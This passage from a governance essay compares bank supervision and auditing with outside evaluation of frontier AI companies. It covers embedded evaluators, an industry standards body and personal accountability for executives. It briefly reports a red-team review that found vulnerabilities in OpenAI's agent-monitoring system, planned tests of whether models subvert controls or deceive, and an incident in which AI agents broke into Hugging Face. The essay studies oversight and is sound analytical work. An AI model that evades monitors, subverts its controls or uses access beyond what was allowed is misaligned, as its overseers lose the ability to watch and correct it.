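Some countries had already tried parts of the triangle, with mixed results. The Swiss supervisor sent licensed audit firms to examine banks on its behalf, but the banks paid them. The International Monetary Fund objected in 2014 and preferred to have the firms paid from a fund that the banks would finance and the supervisor would administer. Hong Kong's supervisor could not reject an auditor whose competence or independence it doubted. Auditors' work was also uneven. A 2014 survey of audit inspections at the most important financial institutions found that inspectors had faulted the testing of internal controls in 27% of the audits they examined. These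 faults meant that the auditors had done less than their standards required, not necessarily that the accounts were wrong.

Arndorfer and Minto found no research that tested a model like theirs, so it rests on reasoning, much as the Three Lines model does. Silicon Valley Bank is an awkward case for their model because the bank failed even though its supervisors, the fourth line, had found and documented the main problems. It failed partly because they did not use their powers forcefully enough. Georgios Vousinas has since proposed a five-line version for financial institutions. As described in the previous section, each added line contributes little if it relies on the same information as the others.

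### Combined assurance

Combined assurance, also called integrated assurance, coordinates the groups that check a company's risks and controls so that they do not all examine the same thing and the board gets a single picture. Internal audit, risk management and compliance share plans and findings but keep their separate roles. The IIA's standards also require the chief audit executive to coordinate with external assurance providers and to consider relying on their work.

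Most organisations have made little progress with it. Wolters Kluwer, which sells audit software, surveyed nearly 2,000 risk, audit and compliance professionals in 2026. It found that 60% of organisations had not started or were at an early stage, and only 9% had a mature programme.

For an AI company, the benefit of coordinating internal and outside checks depends on what the checkers share. Sharing plans helps because outside evaluators can skip work that internal auditors have already done, such as reviewing access to the model weights, and use the time for other checks. Sharing evidence is riskier, because evaluators who rely on the company's own test results also take on any mistakes in them. Some duplication is therefore worth keeping, especially in tests for dangerous abilities, even if an audit chief focused on efficiency would remove it.

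### METR's three weeks at OpenAI

METR, the nonprofit evaluator mentioned earlier, began by reviewing what companies wrote about themselves, and it was willing to disagree with them publicly. In May 2026, it reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report on AI speeding up AI research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had cited a survey about the use of its model, but METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the sample size and the way Anthropic had framed the questions.

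That kind of review can expose a weak argument, but reviewers who see only a company's case cannot easily find a problem that the company has missed. METR got a closer look at OpenAI that summer, in an exercise described in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026). From 21 July to 11 August, one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, tested the system that OpenAI uses to watch its own AI agents for misbehaviour. They wanted to know how much of the agents' activity the system covered and whether an agent could in principle disable or subvert it. They could read OpenAI's internal code, the system's configuration and internal documents, and they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers.

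The two evaluators worked under escort, on OpenAI devices that stayed on the premises. They found several new vulnerabilities. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI has told them that it has fixed all the vulnerabilities that affect its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes when they published.

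OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators had agreed not to disclose the redactions independently, although they had been able to do so in some earlier work. They said they expected more transparency next time. The exercise was valuable to OpenAI as advice, since it learned of faults that its own staff had missed. It was much weaker as assurance to outsiders, because a reader of the summary cannot tell how much is missing or whether the faults have been fixed.

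### The pledge of employee-level access

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower AI development. He also committed Anthropic in the essay to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that day that his company would do the same. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reproduces his post.

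Anthropic began to carry out its pledge a month later, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a METR team had started work. Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues.

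The biggest difference from the summer exercise at OpenAI is in the publication terms. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* notes that researchers had worried that the leading companies could use publication restrictions to influence reviews. METR can publish its assessments of Anthropic without approval. The company can ask it to remove only narrow kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can then state publicly what kind of material it removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified.

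Anthropic has three tiers of outside evaluators, and METR is so far the only one in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need the company's permission to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval. Readers therefore learn little from a statement that outsiders have evaluated an Anthropic model unless they know the evaluators' tier.

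OpenAI's version came on 16 November, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the methods used to control them, as Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's tests for behaviour such as deception. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

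Critics soon objected that this was not what Altman had promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but points out that the pilots are short and that the assessors have no access to the company's internal chat and can speak to only some of the staff. None of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which an internal auditor would want to check first. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the outside team. Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but OpenAI itself acknowledges in a footnote to its announcement that METR's assessment is narrower than the one METR had proposed in October.

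The terms are still better than they were in July. Apollo can explain publicly how any redactions affect its conclusions, and OpenAI cannot ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

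| Arrangement | Length | What the outsiders can see | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI | Three weeks in July and August 2026 | Code, documents and about a dozen staff, for one monitoring system | OpenAI could redact the public summary; evaluators could not independently disclose redactions |
| METR at Anthropic | Since October 2026; pledged as permanent | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | No approval needed; narrow redactions, which METR can describe |
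| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four months, agreed in November 2026 | Selected models, training records and staff | OpenAI can request redactions; Apollo can explain their effect |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks, agreed in November 2026 | Selected models, alignment tests and staff | No public results on models used only inside OpenAI |

Both companies have also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose voluntary commitments include independent evaluation. UA.News lists Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI as the other signatories. OpenAI says its four assessments support its commitments under the Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The Accord is easier to satisfy than Altman's pledge because evaluators can be independent without having an employee's access.

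### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

These arrangements cover the external auditors in Arndorfer and Minto's triangle. Much less is in place for the supervisor, at least in the United States. The federal government has a testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but its director resigned in July 2026 after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). People in the industry also doubt that the center has the expertise and money to examine the newest models properly.

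Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have responded by planning their own body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* first reported the plan on 24 September 2026. The companies intended to proceed without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. No launch had become public by early December.

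Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly planning an AI safety organization. The fullest account outside The Information is 李's Chinese-language article *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, which reports that the White House had considered a joint public-private regulator and drafted an order, but the effort stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia opposed it. Officials then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first. The new body would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, define what the companies' voluntary commitments require in practice and accredit independent auditors. The planners had not decided whether it should test models itself.

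Accrediting auditors may prove the most useful of these tasks, because each company now decides for itself who is qualified to examine it. The planners would also have to resolve a conflict of interest, because their list of possible scientific advisers includes Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and METR would presumably seek accreditation. They had not yet approached everyone on the list.

*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Authority is modelled on FINRA, the private body that regulates American stockbrokers. The comparison makes the plan sound stronger than it is, because FINRA answers to a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, and brokers cannot simply leave it if they dislike a ruling. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, also cited FINRA when he proposed a standards body in July, but he wanted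 the US government to back it. Without that backing, the Authority's main sanction would be the embarrassment a member would face for failing an assessment or leaving.

### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), the best-known American law on the subject, does not require outside audits. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks that describes how they use third parties to assess those risks and the safeguards against them. When they release a new model, they must also disclose the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved. A company could therefore comply by explaining that it had used outsiders very little. If a large developer violates the law or its own framework, the state can fine it up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.5% of the cost of waiting in the release example.

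This approach is called "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, explains the reasoning. Companies hold most of the technical expertise, so the law lets them design their own safety practices but requires them to publish evidence that government bodies can check. Lawmakers gain information before they commit to detailed rules that might soon be out of date. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

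The report recommends that California strengthen the network of people and organisations able to evaluate models, make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. The first recommendation matters most for a fourth line, because a state's right to check a company's evidence is of little use if nobody outside the companies can judge that evidence.

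Outside evaluators in Australia currently need a company's invitation, but on 10 November 2026 the government announced legislation that would require frontier AI companies to allow independent evaluation of their models. The plan includes a new regulator and significant penalties. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, cautions that there is no draft bill yet, no starting date and no definition of which companies would be covered.

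### Licensed verifiers

Governments could also encourage companies to accept outside checks by rewarding them. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that the government license private bodies to certify AI developers. Joining would be voluntary, and developers that met a heightened standard of care would gain protection from tort liability (lawsuits for damages) when customers misuse their models. Several certifying bodies could compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking, under government supervision.

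Ball argues that an ordinary regulator would adapt too slowly and that nobody yet knows which way of checking AI companies works best, so it makes sense to try several ways. He also wants verifiers to examine the whole company instead of individual models. Developers update models constantly, so a certificate for one version is soon out of date. Examining the company would also cover models that it uses only internally, which a check at release would miss.

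The reward makes the company less cautious, as the release example shows. If protection from lawsuits halves the share of the harm that the company expects to bear, from a tenth to a twentieth, the harm *H* at which it would choose to wait doubles from about $6.7 billion to about $13.3 billion. The verifier's standard has to be strict enough to make up for this lost caution. But developers choose their verifier, so they have a reason to prefer a lenient one, and verifiers have a reason to be lenient. Ball recognises the danger of such a race to the bottom and includes safeguards against it. Preventing it would depend largely on whether the government was willing to discipline a verifier popular with the industry.

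### The lesson from Meta's Oversight Board

Kenji Yoshino and Ronaldo Lemos sit on the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its decisions about what people may post on Facebook and Instagram. In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (2026), they argue that AI companies should create outside bodies that have the power to make binding decisions on specific cases, as well as access. They also think a company should have to respond publicly to any further recommendations from such a body.

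They consider secure funding and tenure just as important. Funding should be irrevocable so that a company cannot withdraw it after an unwelcome decision. Members should serve fixed, staggered terms and be removable only for cause. The body should judge the company against standards that it cannot change for convenience, and publish its reasons.

According to Yoshino and Lemos, the Board has issued more than 200 decisions that required Meta to leave a post up or take it down. It has also made more than 300 recommendations, about 75% of which Meta has adopted in whole or in part. The adoption figure is the Board's own count, and adopting part of a recommendation can mean very little. Still, no AI evaluator has a comparable record of decisions that a company had to obey.

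The record is less helpful on whether an AI company would let an outside body delay a release, which is the decision that matters most here. Restoring a deleted post costs Meta almost nothing, and most of the Board's influence over wider policy comes from recommendations that Meta can refuse. In the release example, a four-week delay would cost the company $200 million. Meta's acceptance of small binding decisions does not show that an AI company would accept large ones. The proposals on funding and tenure would still help a body that could only publish, and the embedded evaluators currently have neither protection.

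### Objections to a fourth line

The most common objection is that outside evaluators depend on the companies they evaluate. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners, and says these companies have given it access and tokens (the units used to measure model use), both of which it needs for its research. An evaluator that embarrassed every company would soon have no models to evaluate. Goodfire's position looks even more awkward. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and was turned down, and he compares Goodfire's assessment to contract work.

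METR criticized Anthropic in May, and five months later Anthropic gave it more access than before, which is some evidence against the objection. But this is only one case, and the criticism did not threaten a launch. Few people have the relevant expertise, and some move to AI companies. Since the Carnegie report, one of its authors has joined Anthropic, and Ball, who was an adviser, has joined OpenAI. OpenAI's protocols for its assessors include disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods, which should help with the most obvious cases. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) mentions AEF-1, a standard on the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluators. A standard lets readers compare evaluations, but it cannot make a company grant access. The fund that the IMF recommended for Swiss bank audits would deal with income better, and a law such as Australia's would deal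 with access.

Outside audit teams may also be too small. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security consultant Jacob Krell argues that six people cannot audit a frontier AI company. Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station permanently in large banks, but Krell replies that those banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established process. He expects METR's six to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. This is only an opinion, but it fits METR's recent experience. The team that investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face had six days on site. It had so much material that it delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement it considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

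Permanent access removes the complaint that evaluators see only snapshots, but it creates another risk, which bank regulators know well. Arndorfer and Minto explain that many countries limit how long an audit firm can serve one client, because auditors lose their objectivity as they become close to it. METR's staff now share an office with Anthropic's researchers, who have been encouraged to treat them as colleagues. That should give METR's staff a good deal of information, but METR may need to rotate them before they adopt Anthropic's point of view.

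Outside checks may also give false comfort. Arndorfer and Minto describe an "expectations gap" in banking, where the ratios of capital to assets that investors watch most closely did not receive the same audit as the accounts printed beside them. Similarly, people who hear that four respected organisations are assessing OpenAI could easily assume that one of them examines its decisions to release models, but none has that task in the first phase. In a second assessment early in 2027, Transluce hopes to see how test results inform those decisions. Apollo has agreed to list the questions it could not assess, which is a sensible precaution, though few people will read the list.

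A different concern with industry bodies is that established companies will write rules to suit themselves. The Standards Authority would set the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation, and its three founders are among the strongest competitors in the market. 李 reports that Meta and many developers of open models would probably fall outside the first round of evaluations but could come under the standards later if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry fear that these developers would then face rules they had no part in writing. The danger is modest while membership is voluntary, but it would grow if governments or large customers required the Authority's approval, because a fixed cost that Google would hardly notice could keep a small developer out of the market. Ball's competing verifiers would reduce this problem but make leniency more likely.

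Meta draws the broader conclusion that no single public or private body should govern AI and that each developer should take responsibility for the safety of its own products. Zuckerberg has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards. Huang similarly regards safety as an engineering problem for companies to solve. This view has some merit, because developers know their systems best and a company that cannot point to an outside approval has fewer excuses when something goes wrong. Some critics of the Three Lines model complain that putting several people in charge leaves nobody in charge, and they could make the same objection to four lines.

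The weakness of Meta's case is that even the best engineers can't close the gap between private and public losses in the release example. Its case would be more convincing if developers had to pay for all the harm they caused, but a disaster could still cost more than any company could pay. Meta has also signed the White House Accord, which includes a commitment to independent evaluation, so it seems to object more to common standards than to outside checks in general.

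### The release example with a fourth line

In the release example, the fourth line mainly changes who finds out about the 30% estimate. Evaluators with an employee's access, like METR's at Anthropic, could learn of it soon after company staff recorded it, and could question how staff had reached it or run different tests. A team whose agreement covered only one training run or one set of tests might never hear of it. Management would still decide whether to release, and none of the evaluators could stop it. They could take their concerns to executives or directors and, under METR's terms, publish an assessment without the company's consent, but 14 days is little time to check the evidence and write it up. A regulator with power over releases could order a delay if somebody told it in time, but an evaluator bound by confidentiality might not be free to do so. Afterwards, the company could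 no longer plausibly claim that nobody had seen the danger, because outsiders would have their own record of the estimate and of what management did with it.

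## Named managers who answer personally for a risk

A record of who saw a danger is more useful if the company had already decided who was responsible for dealing with it. Two schemes assign each important risk to a named person. Tim Leech, a risk consultant based in Canada, promotes one in which managers report to the board on their own risks. Any company can adopt it on its own. The other is a British law for banks and other financial firms, which lets regulators fine a senior manager personally for failing to take reasonable steps.

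### Leech's five lines of assurance

Leech's scheme begins with an objectives register, a list of the results a company needs for long-term success. Some objectives create value, such as gaining market share, and others preserve it, such as publishing reliable accounts. Senior managers choose the objectives, with the board's oversight, and give each one an owner. Leech writes in *Is Internal Audit the next BlackBerry?* that the owner reports upward on the residual risk, meaning the chance of missing the objective even with safeguards in place. Senior managers also decide how thoroughly the owner must assess the risk and how much independent checking they want. The chief executive then tells the board which objectives carry residual risk outside its tolerance, how serious the situation is and what managers plan to do.

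The Conference Board's *Rethinking the Traditional “Three Lines of Defense” Risk Management Model* (2019), a guest article by Leech, names the five lines. The chief executive and other top executives form one line and own some of the objectives, and the leaders of work units own the rest. Specialist units maintain the process, internal audit tells the board whether the process is reliable, and the board is the last line. The IIA also gives executives and directors a part, so calling them lines mostly changes the label. The change in who writes the risk reports is more important.

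Leech and Parveen Gupta argue in SF Magazine, a journal for management accountants, that the Three Lines model assumes a weak first line. They say companies make managers responsible for risks but do not train them to assess those risks formally or require them to report the results. Risk staff and auditors, who know less about the business, try to assess the risks for them. Leech compares this to factories that once relied on an inspection department to catch faults in production. He and Gupta also complain that risk departments give boards lists of "top risks" without estimating how likely the company is to miss a given objective.

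Gupta and Leech trace the habit partly to regulators. In 2003 the US Securities and Exchange Commission drafted a rule under which managers would assess their own financial controls and the outside auditor would check that assessment. The final version had auditors form their own opinion of the controls instead. They regard the draft as one of the few times a regulator has asked for a strong first line.

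Their description of the Three Lines model is somewhat unfair. The model lets a company have managers assess and report their own risks, which they would do under Schuett's plan but not under the European Code. AI companies therefore have to decide whether managers should do this, whichever scheme they say they follow.

The evidence for a strong first line is thin. Gupta and Leech report that in nearly all the failures they studied, managers were not primarily responsible for assessing risks and reporting them to the board. But most large companies work that way, so most failures would happen in such companies even if the arrangement did no harm. Gupta and Leech don't compare these companies with ones that have a strong first line, and Leech runs a firm that helps companies adopt his approach. UBS is also a difficult case for them, because its traders would have told the board that their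 mortgage securities were safe.

Another weakness of Leech's scheme is that the register determines what internal auditors examine, and senior managers help decide which objectives get independent checks. Auditors can point out a missing objective, and they report to the board when they doubt an owner's claim to be within tolerance. But a chief executive who doesn't want auditors to examine release decisions has more influence over their plans than the IIA would allow. An AI company could fix this by letting the board alone decide which safety objectives the auditors test.

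### One entry in an AI company's register

An entry for a model that is already on the market might look like this, with invented figures.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Objective | The model does not give unskilled people working help in breaking into company networks |
| Owner | Head of product |
| Measure of residual risk | Share of testers' attempts that get past the safeguards |
| Tolerance | No more than 0.5% |
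| Latest result | 14 of 2,000 attempts, or 0.7% |
| Status | Outside tolerance |
| Plan | Retrain the filter within three weeks and test again |
| Independent assurance | Internal audit has a second team repeat the test each quarter |

The owner has to tell the board that the risk is too high, which is better than a risk register entry that reads only "cyber misuse: amber". But 14 successes in 2,000 attempts are consistent with a true rate anywhere between about 0.4% and 1.2%. An owner who honestly hopes the rate is below the limit could rerun the test and report the better result. Auditors therefore need to know how many tests the owner ran, as well as the reported result.

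The tolerance needs checking too. A limit of 0.5% looks strict, but attackers can try more than once. If every attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, someone who made 100 attempts would get through at least once with probability

1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 39%.

This might surprise directors who approved the limit. Explaining it to them is a good use of the specialists, who in Leech's scheme help the owner assess and report the risk.

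### The British regime for senior managers

Leech's owners answer only to their own company, but the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, in force for British banks since March 2016, makes senior managers answer to regulators as well. It is run by the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how financial firms treat customers and markets. Parliament created the regime after the bank failures of the financial crisis, when senior bankers had escaped blame by pleading ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. The PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) quotes the view of the parliamentary commission that proposed it that "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere". The regime now covers insurers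 and most other financial firms.

A firm needs a regulator's approval before someone takes up a senior management role. These roles include the chief executive, the heads of finance and operations, and the part-time directors who chair the board or its audit and risk committees. The regulator considers whether the candidate is fit and proper for the job. In the year to September 2020, the PRA received 1,360 applications and approved 1,146, while firms withdrew 98. The PRA had never formally rejected anyone by then, although some firms may have withdrawn candidates they expected it to refuse.

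Every senior manager has a statement of responsibilities, which sets out the duties that person must answer for. Regulators also require a firm to assign certain responsibilities to a senior manager, such as its whistleblowing arrangements and its use of outside suppliers. A management responsibilities map combines all this in one account of how the firm is run. A supervisor can use the map to find a duty that nobody holds, or one that two people each believe the other holds.

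Under the duty of responsibility, if a firm breaks a rule in an area that a senior manager is responsible for, the regulator can penalise that manager for not having taken reasonable steps to prevent it. The government first planned to presume the manager responsible unless he or she could prove otherwise. It dropped the presumption after critics warned that it would put people off senior jobs, and Mondaq's *Individual Accountability* explains that the regulator now has to prove its case. Separate conduct rules require senior managers to take reasonable steps to control their part of the business and to delegate carefully.

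What counts as "reasonable" depends on the job, the size of the risk and what the manager could have known. A bad outcome does not prove a breach, but a manager can still be in breach when a subordinate or supplier made the actual mistake. The regime also works through older pay rules, under which banks must defer part of senior managers' bonuses and can cancel the deferred part or recover money already paid.

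### Staley and Abarca

The first case was against Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays. In June 2016 the bank received an anonymous letter, some of it critical of him, and he tried to identify its author. The FCA and the PRA fined him a total of £642,430 in 2018 for failing to act with due care. Each regulator set its penalty at 10% of his relevant annual income, before a 30% discount for settling early. They also required the managers responsible for whistleblowing at Barclays to attest personally, every year until the end of 2020, that its systems were sound. The regulators punished Staley for his own conduct, not for a risk that someone else had mishandled, so the case offers little evidence of how they judge the owner of a risk.

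Carlos Abarca's case is more useful. He was chief information officer of TSB, a bank with about 5.2 million customers, when it moved to a new computer system in April 2018. The move disrupted online banking, telephone banking and all 550 branches, and some problems lasted for months. TSB's risk register named Abarca as the owner of the risk that the move would make its operations unstable. He had already helped postpone the move once because the bank was not ready.

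About two weeks before the move, the supplier, which belonged to TSB's Spanish parent, sent a letter saying it was confident that the system was ready. Some tests were still unfinished, and the supplier's contractors had qualified their assurances. Abarca wrote in a memo supporting the launch that the bank could rely on the letter, but he did not explain why, and the board's papers did not include the letter. Before joining TSB, he had been chief executive of the supplier's Spanish arm. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2023) concludes that he relied too heavily on the letter and should have investigated further. The PRA fined him £81,620, reduced from £116,600 for early settlement. It had already fined the bank £18.9 million after a similar discount.

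At an AI company, an executive could likewise get a short statement from the safety team that a model is ready while some tests are still running, and the qualifications could drop out before the summary reaches the board. Under the standard the PRA applied to Abarca, the executive would have to read the underlying results and challenge them. However, naming an owner did not prevent the failure at TSB. It let the regulator establish who should have checked, but only five years later.

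### Evaluations and enforcement

The PRA's 2020 evaluation of the regime was favourable. Of the senior managers who answered its survey, 94% said the regime had changed behaviour for the better, and around 70% of the PRA's own supervisors said it helped them hold individuals to account. Reid objects in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* that the survey covered less than 10% of the firms involved. A bigger problem is that the PRA was asking the questions, because a manager whose career depends on its approval has little reason to tell it that its regime has failed. The PRA itself urges caution about the results.

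An independent survey by the Banking Standards Board gives better evidence. The board asked bank employees whether their senior leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong, and the share who agreed rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. The improvement is modest, and other reforms may explain part of it because the survey had no comparison group outside the regime. The group of banks surveyed also changed over the period.

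The regulators later reported similar figures. In the FCA's *Senior Managers & Certification Regime Review Consultation Paper* (2025), 89% of respondents agreed that the regime had made it easier to hold individuals to account, and 71% agreed that it had improved conduct and soundness. Only 57% thought the regime had made it easier for firms to discipline their own staff. Several respondents said that regulators had punished too few people and taken too long, and feared that managers would stop taking the threat of punishment seriously.

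By 8 July 2025 the FCA had opened 98 investigations into suspected breaches of the conduct rules. These had led to eight fines, six of them with a ban, and 22 investigations were still open. The figures exclude penalties that might still be appealed. The conduct rules cover most staff, so only some of the cases concern senior managers. The FCA's *Reference Case Number*, a reply to a freedom-of-information request, gives outcomes for 30 cases involving senior managers that the FCA had closed since the start of 2022. Two ended in a fine or public censure, and the other 28 ended with no formal action.

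This low rate is hard to interpret. Perhaps most of those managers had acted reasonably, or perhaps the FCA could not prove otherwise. If an executive under investigation had the same 2-in-30 chance of a fine the size of Abarca's, the expected fine would be about £5,400. The investigation itself, which can hang over a career for years, is probably a greater deterrent than the fine, but it affects innocent and guilty managers alike. The FCA has since become more active. The law firm Ashurst counts seven senior managers, three of them chief executives, among the 45 individuals in cases that the FCA opened between November 2024 and July 2025.

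Both regulators say they use the regime mainly for supervision. After a meeting with a bank, the PRA will often write to ask which senior manager is responsible for fixing a problem. This takes little time or effort, and nobody has to prove misconduct. These requests may well account for more of the regime's effect than the fines do.

### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

After ten years, the government and the regulators are making the regime lighter. They aim to halve the administrative burden while keeping individual accountability. The regulators consulted on a first set of changes in July 2025 and published final rules in April 2026. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA and PRA finalise rules on SMCR Phase 1 reforms* (2026) reports that most took effect on 24 April. They are modest changes, such as simpler rules for temporary cover when a senior manager leaves.

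The second phase would go further but needs an act of Parliament. In HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), the government plans to allow regulators to let firms make their own checks for some senior appointments and then simply notify them. It would also remove the detailed rules on statements of responsibilities from the statute and leave regulators to write their own. Finally, it would remove the statutory certification requirement, which makes firms confirm each year that less senior staff in risky jobs are fit for them. Firms complained that this produced thousands of assessments with little benefit.

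A minority of respondents warned that without advance approval, a firm might appoint an unsuitable person under pressure from its headquarters. An AI regulator could probably manage to approve the handful of people who decide on training and release, but certifying every researcher each year would use up staff it needs elsewhere. BCLP's *SM&CR 2.0* describes new guidance that adds to senior managers' duties. Since 1 September 2026, they should take reasonable steps to make sure that staff promptly escalate anything the firm has to tell a regulator. AI companies could apply the same rule to worrying test results.

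### Personal accountability for AI executives

The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 impose their penalties on companies. The European Code assigns executives roles that resemble a responsibilities map, but the AI Office does not approve the people who fill them.

California's legislature came closer to personal accountability in 2024 with SB 1047, which the governor vetoed. The bill would have required a developer's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, to sign an annual statement of compliance. An earlier version required the developer to certify compliance under penalty of perjury, but lawmakers removed the perjury provision before passing the bill. Britain's Online Safety Act, which covers social media and search services, has a narrower rule. When the regulator, Ofcom, demands information from a service, it can require the company to name a senior manager. That manager can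 face prosecution if the company fails to comply and the manager did not take all reasonable steps to prevent this.

Since 2002, the chief executives and chief financial officers of listed American companies have had to personally certify their companies' accounts, and knowingly signing a false certificate is a crime. An AI equivalent could require an executive to certify before each major release that the company has run every test in its published framework and given the board the full results. This would be easier to enforce than a statement that the model is safe, because an investigator could check it against the records. Some industries and companies already name such a person, such as the accountable executive in aviation or Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer.

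The harder problem is defining reasonable steps for an AI executive. Bank regulators can compare a manager with hundreds of others in similar jobs, but only a few companies build frontier models, and all of them might skip the same expensive test. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) explains that American courts hearing negligence cases against companies consider industry custom but do not let it excuse an unreasonable practice. It cites a 1932 case in which a tugboat had no working radio receiver. Few tugs had one, but the court still found the owner at fault because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo lost. A regulator could apply the same reasoning to an executive who skipped a test that no competitor ran either.

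The British regime currently applies to AI only through the financial firms that use it. According to Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026), the FCA has begun to consider how senior managers can meet their duties when their firms use AI. A bank executive may therefore have to answer personally for relying on a model, but the regime doesn't cover the executive at the AI company who released it.

### Whether a single owner helps

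The best argument for having a single owner is that it prevents the diffuse responsibility seen at Credit Suisse before Archegos defaulted. The FCA's respondents said clearer duties had made part-time directors more willing to challenge executives. But some also said boards now looked to the responsible manager for guidance and answers. This could be a problem at an AI company, where most directors know far less about dangerous capabilities than the owner does and may stop asking about them because someone else is responsible.

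Owners also have a motive to hide bad news because they are assessing their own work. Leech relies on internal audit to catch this, which works only if the auditors have their own tests, as in the register entry above. Personal liability makes concealment more dangerous for an owner who already knows about a problem, but it can also make an owner prefer not to know. Regulators can counter this by treating a failure to look as a failure to take reasonable steps, as the PRA did with Abarca. Owners may also go after the people who bring bad news, as Staley's case shows, so a company needs a way for staff to report a risk without going through its owner.

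Personal accountability may also encourage defensive paperwork. A minority of the FCA's respondents said that some senior managers might retreat into silos and concentrate on protecting themselves. An executive who expects to have to prove they took reasonable steps will want signed assurances from everybody below, and those people will want them from their own staff. The letter Abarca relied on was one such assurance. The PRA gave him little credit for it, which should teach other executives that collecting assurances is no substitute for checking. Kierans and colleagues are more optimistic, arguing that good documentation lowers a responsible developer's legal exposure. They want companies to record how they weighed risks against benefits and why. Such a record is much more useful if staff write it before the decision than if lawyers assemble it afterwards.

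The most serious objection for AI companies is that no single executive controls the risk. A model's dangerous abilities depend on its training data, on later training and on how hard the testers tried, while the harm also depends on filters, security and customers. The head of product in the register entry can retrain a filter but cannot order the research department to train the model differently. Banks have had the same problem. In a later case the PRA fined Iain Hunter of Wyelands Bank £119,000, according to Linklaters' *New SMCR fine*. At different times he had carried out some or all of the duties of chief executive, chief risk officer and finance chief. A&O Shearman's *Former chief executive of bank fined for failing to take reasonable steps* calls this unusual and says responsibility for weak systems and controls will rarely rest with one senior manager.

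The British approach is to divide such a risk into parts and judge each manager on his or her own part. This is fairer than blaming one person for everything, but it brings back the gaps between parts that a single owner was supposed to close. For a model release, it would be better to make the executive who can postpone it responsible for the whole decision, and to require separate owners of testing, safeguards and security to report to that executive in writing. At most AI companies this executive would probably be the chief executive. Anyone more junior could be blamed for harm that he or she had no power to prevent.

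Personal liability may also discourage good candidates. Firms told the Treasury that Britain's regime deters some international recruits, particularly from the United States. People who understand frontier models are scarcer than bankers and could move to a country without such a rule. The damage should be limited if the law covers only a few top executives, who are well paid partly for taking responsibility.

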